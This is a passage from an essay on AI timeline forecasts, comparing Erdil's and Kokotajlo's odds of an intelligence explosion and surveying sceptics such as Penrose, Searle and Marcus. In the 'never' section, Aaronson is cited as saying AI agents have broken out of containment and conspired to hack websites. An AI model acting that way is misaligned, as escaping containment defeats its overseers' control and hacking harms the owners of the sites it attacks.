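In a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, the other participant, put the chance above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether better software alone, with a fixed supply of chips and data, could keep speeding up AI research through many rounds of improvement. Erdil thinks the evidence that it could is too weak to justify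 high confidence. His median forecast for full automation is 2040.

That makes Erdil one of the slower forecasters in this group, but his date is still more than 70 years earlier than the 2023 survey's median for all occupations. He also expects AI to be able to beat any game on the video-game store Steam by the end of 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Who still says "never"

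Twenty years ago, many computer scientists dismissed the subject but said they would worry when they saw certain signs. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that the usual list included AI agents that break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI that solves major mathematical problems, even the Clay Millennium Problems. He says his most sceptical colleagues would have endorsed this list at the time. These things have now happened, and Aaronson has no patience with people who respond by naming a new sign to wait for.

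Those who still rule out human-level performance rely on one of three mathematical arguments: Penrose's from Gödel's theorem, Landgrebe and Smith's from complex systems, or van Rooij and Guest's from the intractability of learning.

Followers of Searle say "never" only about programs having minds, and could agree with Kokotajlo about every date.

Gary Marcus objects to large language models as a route to human-level intelligence and to other people's dates for its arrival, not to the idea that a machine could reach it, though he is often read that way. He has spent years recommending a different design, which would make little sense if he thought no design could work.
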